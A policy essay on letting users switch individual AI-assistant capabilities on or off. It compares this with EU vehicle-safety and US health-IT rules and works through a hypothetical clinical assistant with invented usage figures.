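The closest published figures are about choosing a model. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one from a menu. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison takes this as evidence that few people had used the old menu to choose a better model.

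Altman's figures are daily, so they understate how many people ever chose a reasoning model. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reports the figure for free users without mentioning this. If every Plus user had chosen a reasoning model one day a week, the daily share would have been about 14%. The 7% Altman reported could mean that half of Plus users chose one once a week, or that the same 7% chose one every day.

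Other things may also have affected the figures. Reasoning models were slower, and people may have tried them more in the days after a heavily promoted launch. Altman was also defending tighter usage limits for Plus subscribers at the time. Still, curiosity alone probably can't explain why free users' daily use rose at least sevenfold once they no longer had to find the setting.

A serious objection to relying on switches is that most users may never change them. Suppose a capability does more harm than good for 400 of a product's 1,000 users, and only one user in ten ever changes a setting. If the people it harms are no more likely than others to look for the switch, only about 40 of them will turn it off. The other 360 depend on the default, so developers can't excuse a bad default by pointing to the switch.

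A control that few people use can still matter a great deal to those who do. Fast Company reported that many users were angry when OpenAI removed several older models at the launch of GPT-5, because they had grown attached to those models. A switch also makes little difference to people who never open the menu, if the default suits them.

### How many switches are too many?

Four switches allow 16 combinations, but twenty allow more than a million, which is too many for a developer to test. Few users would read a list of twenty settings, either. Firefox keeps its list short and adds one switch that turns off everything on it. A larger product could group its capabilities, so that a user could stop an assistant from reading, editing and deleting files with one switch, then turn reading back on.

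The position of the switch also matters, because people who want to use it may not find it in a menu. An assistant that rewrites emails should therefore have an option to stop the rewriting beside the rewritten email, as well as in the settings. People are more likely to change a prominent switch by accident, but an undo button can go beside it.

A few well-chosen switches can also leave people with fewer decisions to make. More than half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would never give a coding agent full administrative control of their machine. A switch would let them refuse once. Someone who turns off an agent's ability to delete files no longer has to read and refuse each request to delete one.

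### Failures that affect several capabilities

A car's lane keeping and cruise control are at least partly separate systems, but many of an AI assistant's capabilities may come from a single language model. The developer can't switch off just the part that does arithmetic. Telling the model not to do sums might stop it from answering a maths question, but it could still add up figures wrongly while summarising a budget.

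Switches work better for features that the surrounding software controls. If an assistant has no connection to a user's email account, it can't send an email, whatever the model produces. The software can also block web searches, stored memories and summaries displayed at the top of a document. For a skill like arithmetic, a warning about where the model tends to fail is more useful than a switch that doesn't fully work.

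Capabilities that share a model can also fail together. Suppose an assistant's summaries and draft replies are each wrong 5% of the time. Both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 5% of cases, 20 times as often, if the mistakes always came from the same misreading of a document. A user who then checked the reply against the summary would find that they agree, and might feel reassured even though both are wrong.

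When the same model writes a product's summaries and replies, switching off one capability won't fix the other. Developers who find a shared fault should therefore add it to the record of every capability it affects. They should also start new records when they replace the model, since the old figures may no longer apply. A user of such a product who loses trust in the replies after seeing a bad summary is reasoning well. Developers should help people see which capabilities depend on each other rather than persuade them to judge each one in isolation.

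Other failures are concentrated in certain uses of a single capability. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 2% of summaries of short documents and 20% of summaries of long ones, and four in five documents are short. Its overall error rate is 5.6%, which isn't accurate for either kind of document. A lawyer who mostly reads long contracts and relies on that figure would trust the assistant far too much. Reliability information should therefore give separate rates wherever performance differs this much. People are unlikely to guess the difference themselves. Vafa and colleagues found that people's expectations of language models often don't match where the models fail.

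The software could also switch off a capability in situations where it works badly. The European Commission's rules for emergency lane keeping let a car switch the system off automatically in situations the manufacturer has listed, such as towing a trailer. The system must come back on as soon as the situation ends, and the car must show the driver a constant visual signal whenever it is off. An assistant could similarly decline to summarise documents above a certain length and explain why. The lawyer would then still get summaries of short documents, which an off switch for all summaries would remove.

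### Users who switch off their protection

The people who switch off a safety function may be the ones who need it. Sekadakis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dean and Riexinger, which found that lane keeping assist reduced cars' involvement in the crashes that lane systems are meant to prevent. The reduction was 60% (±16 points). Lane departure warnings reduced involvement by only 3% (±32 points), so they might have helped considerably or not at all. A driver who turns off the steering correction but keeps the warning may think this is a reasonable compromise, while losing most of the protection.

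Switching off a function may also harm people other than the user. If it mainly protects pedestrians or patients, switching it off can make sense for the user but be bad overall. Developers and regulators then have a reason to restrict the switch, even if users judge the function's reliability perfectly.

The European Union's vehicle-safety regulation sets different rules for switching off different functions. Under its current text, speed assist, emergency braking and emergency lane keeping all come back on each time the car starts. Drivers can't deactivate the event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, braking and other data around the time of a crash. Authorities may use these anonymised data only for accident research and analysis, including for approving vehicles. The recorder doesn't help drivers on the road, so their opinion of how well it works is a poor reason for letting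 them switch it off.

Euro NCAP also distinguishes between information and control. To score points, a car must display the speed limit by default on every journey. The function that holds the car to that limit must be easy to turn on or off at any time. This seems sensible, because a wrong number on a screen does less harm than a car that suddenly slows down on a motorway.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also provides for some reliability information. Carmakers should clearly explain these systems' limitations in the user instructions. The European Commission must report by 7 July 2027, and every five years after that, on whether the systems work as intended and how convenient they are for users. It must also examine the error rate of speed assist under real driving conditions. These reports could help regulators set better defaults, but a figure published every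 five years will often be out of date for a driver deciding whether to keep a function on.

### What AI and health-software rules require

The EU's AI Act contains no similar rules for separate functions. Its *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A product whose only switch is a stop button could meet these requirements.

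Article 14 gives more support to the part of the proposal about reliability information. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. If a system does four jobs and is bad at one, an overall accuracy figure would be a poor way to meet this requirement.

Under a 2026 European Union amendment, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

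American rules for health software came closer to requiring separate switches. *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the US government's health-IT office, sets out what record systems needed for certification. The systems had to let a "limited set of identified users" choose which decision-support tools to activate, other than basic checks for drug interactions and allergies. The tools they could choose from included AI predictions and rules based on medical evidence, according to the National Law Review.

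But these rules didn't guarantee that every doctor could switch features on or off. ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) states that the organisation using the software, not its developer, decides who has access to these controls. This makes sense if one person's choice affects colleagues and patients, but it means a hospital's settings may not show whether its doctors trust a tool.

The rules also provided for something like a record of failures. The software had to be able to export feedback on each evidence-based tool, along with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Researchers could link these exports to patients' outcomes. However, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) notes that clinicians didn't have to give feedback, so the record could be nearly empty.

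ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised certification requirements to reduce developers' costs. The proposed version would have ended the requirement for AI "model cards", which describe how a model was built and tested. Officials justified this partly by saying the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

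That is a fair objection to the reliability information in this proposal, since few people may read it. But a lack of demonstrated benefit doesn't show that there is none, and officials also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. An error rate shown beside a switch when a doctor is deciding whether to use a tool might also be more useful than a long technical document.

### A clinical assistant with four capabilities

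An assistant for hospital doctors might draft visit notes, summarise patients' records, warn of dangerous drug combinations, and send routine orders and messages. The table gives invented figures for one doctor in one month. The time saved is what remains after subtracting the time spent checking and correcting the assistant's work.

| Capability | Uses | Effect on the doctor's time | When a mistake usually comes to light | Setting |
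|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting visit notes | 200 | Saves 400 minutes | When the doctor reads the draft | Own switch, stays as set |
| Summarising records | 200 | Saves 200 minutes | Perhaps never, if the summary leaves something out | Own switch, stays as set |
| Warning of dangerous drug combinations | 50 | Costs 25 minutes | When the doctor checks a false warning, or a missed danger harms a patient | Always on |
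| Sending orders and messages | 100 | Saves 100 minutes | After the order or message has gone | Own switch, off at the start of each session |

A doctor who considered only their own time would switch off the drug warnings, the only capability that protects patients from the doctor's own mistakes. They would leave everything else on, including the capability whose mistakes are hardest to reverse. The settings therefore can't depend only on how useful each capability is to the user.

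A separate switch is easiest to justify for note drafting, because the doctor has to read each note before signing it and can judge whether correcting the draft takes longer than writing from scratch. Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes, so the answer will differ between them. The switch should stay where it was left, because a doctor who has tried the drafts and rejected them shouldn't have to turn them off again every morning.

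Summaries also get a persistent switch, but doctors need more help to use it well. They can't see what a summary has left out unless they read the whole record, which defeats the purpose of having a summary. The hospital should have reviewers compare a sample of summaries with the full records, and publish separate error rates for short and long records. If reviewers find serious errors in 10 of 200 summaries, the rate is 5%, with a margin of about three points either way. That is precise enough to rule out a true rate of 15%, but not one of 7%. If the error rate is much higher for long records, the assistant should stop summarising them.

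Only the warnings about the most dangerous drug combinations stay on. In a study by Edrees and colleagues, reviewers approved almost none of the overrides of the most severe alerts, so individual doctors' judgement seems a poor basis for removing these warnings. Doctors can still override a warning for one patient, mute its sound and report it as wrong.

Someone should be responsible for the quality of warnings that doctors can't switch off. If the warnings take each doctor 25 minutes a month, they take up about 42 hours a month in a hospital with 100 doctors. A committee should review the reports and repair or remove warnings that don't justify that time, ward by ward if necessary. Without such reviews, doctors will learn to dismiss the warnings unread, and keeping them always on won't protect anyone.

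The setting that allows the AI to send orders and messages resets to off at the start of each session. Suppose one in 1,000 of these orders and messages goes to the wrong patient. This doctor would see such a mistake about once every ten months, and about 40% of doctors with the same workload would see none in the first nine. Those doctors would understandably come to trust the AI more, but the next mistake would be just as harmful. Some orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, should need individual approval even when the setting is on.

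This reset turns the capability off, while the one in European cars turns emergency braking back on at each start, but both return the setting to the position that does less harm if the user forgets about it. Turning the capability on might take five seconds in each of 20 sessions a month, or less than two minutes, compared with the 100 minutes the capability saves. Doctors may come to press the switch out of habit, so the reset won't make them think carefully every morning, but it will stop one doctor from leaving the capability on for the next person who uses the same computer.

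In this example, one language model produces the notes, summaries and messages, so the drug warnings should use the hospital's own medication list rather than the model's output. If they used the model's summary, a drug missing from the summary would also be missing from the safety check. If the model still reads the record to draft notes, the settings page should also explain that switching off summaries only stops the assistant from displaying them.

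When a doctor switches off a capability, the assistant could offer an optional list of reasons to choose from, such as "often wrong", "interrupts me" and "I prefer to do this myself". Developers shouldn't treat the answers as a measure of trust, but many answers of "often wrong" from one department would be a good reason to audit that department's notes. If a later version cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, the assistant could mention this once to the doctors who had switched the capability off, without switching it back on.
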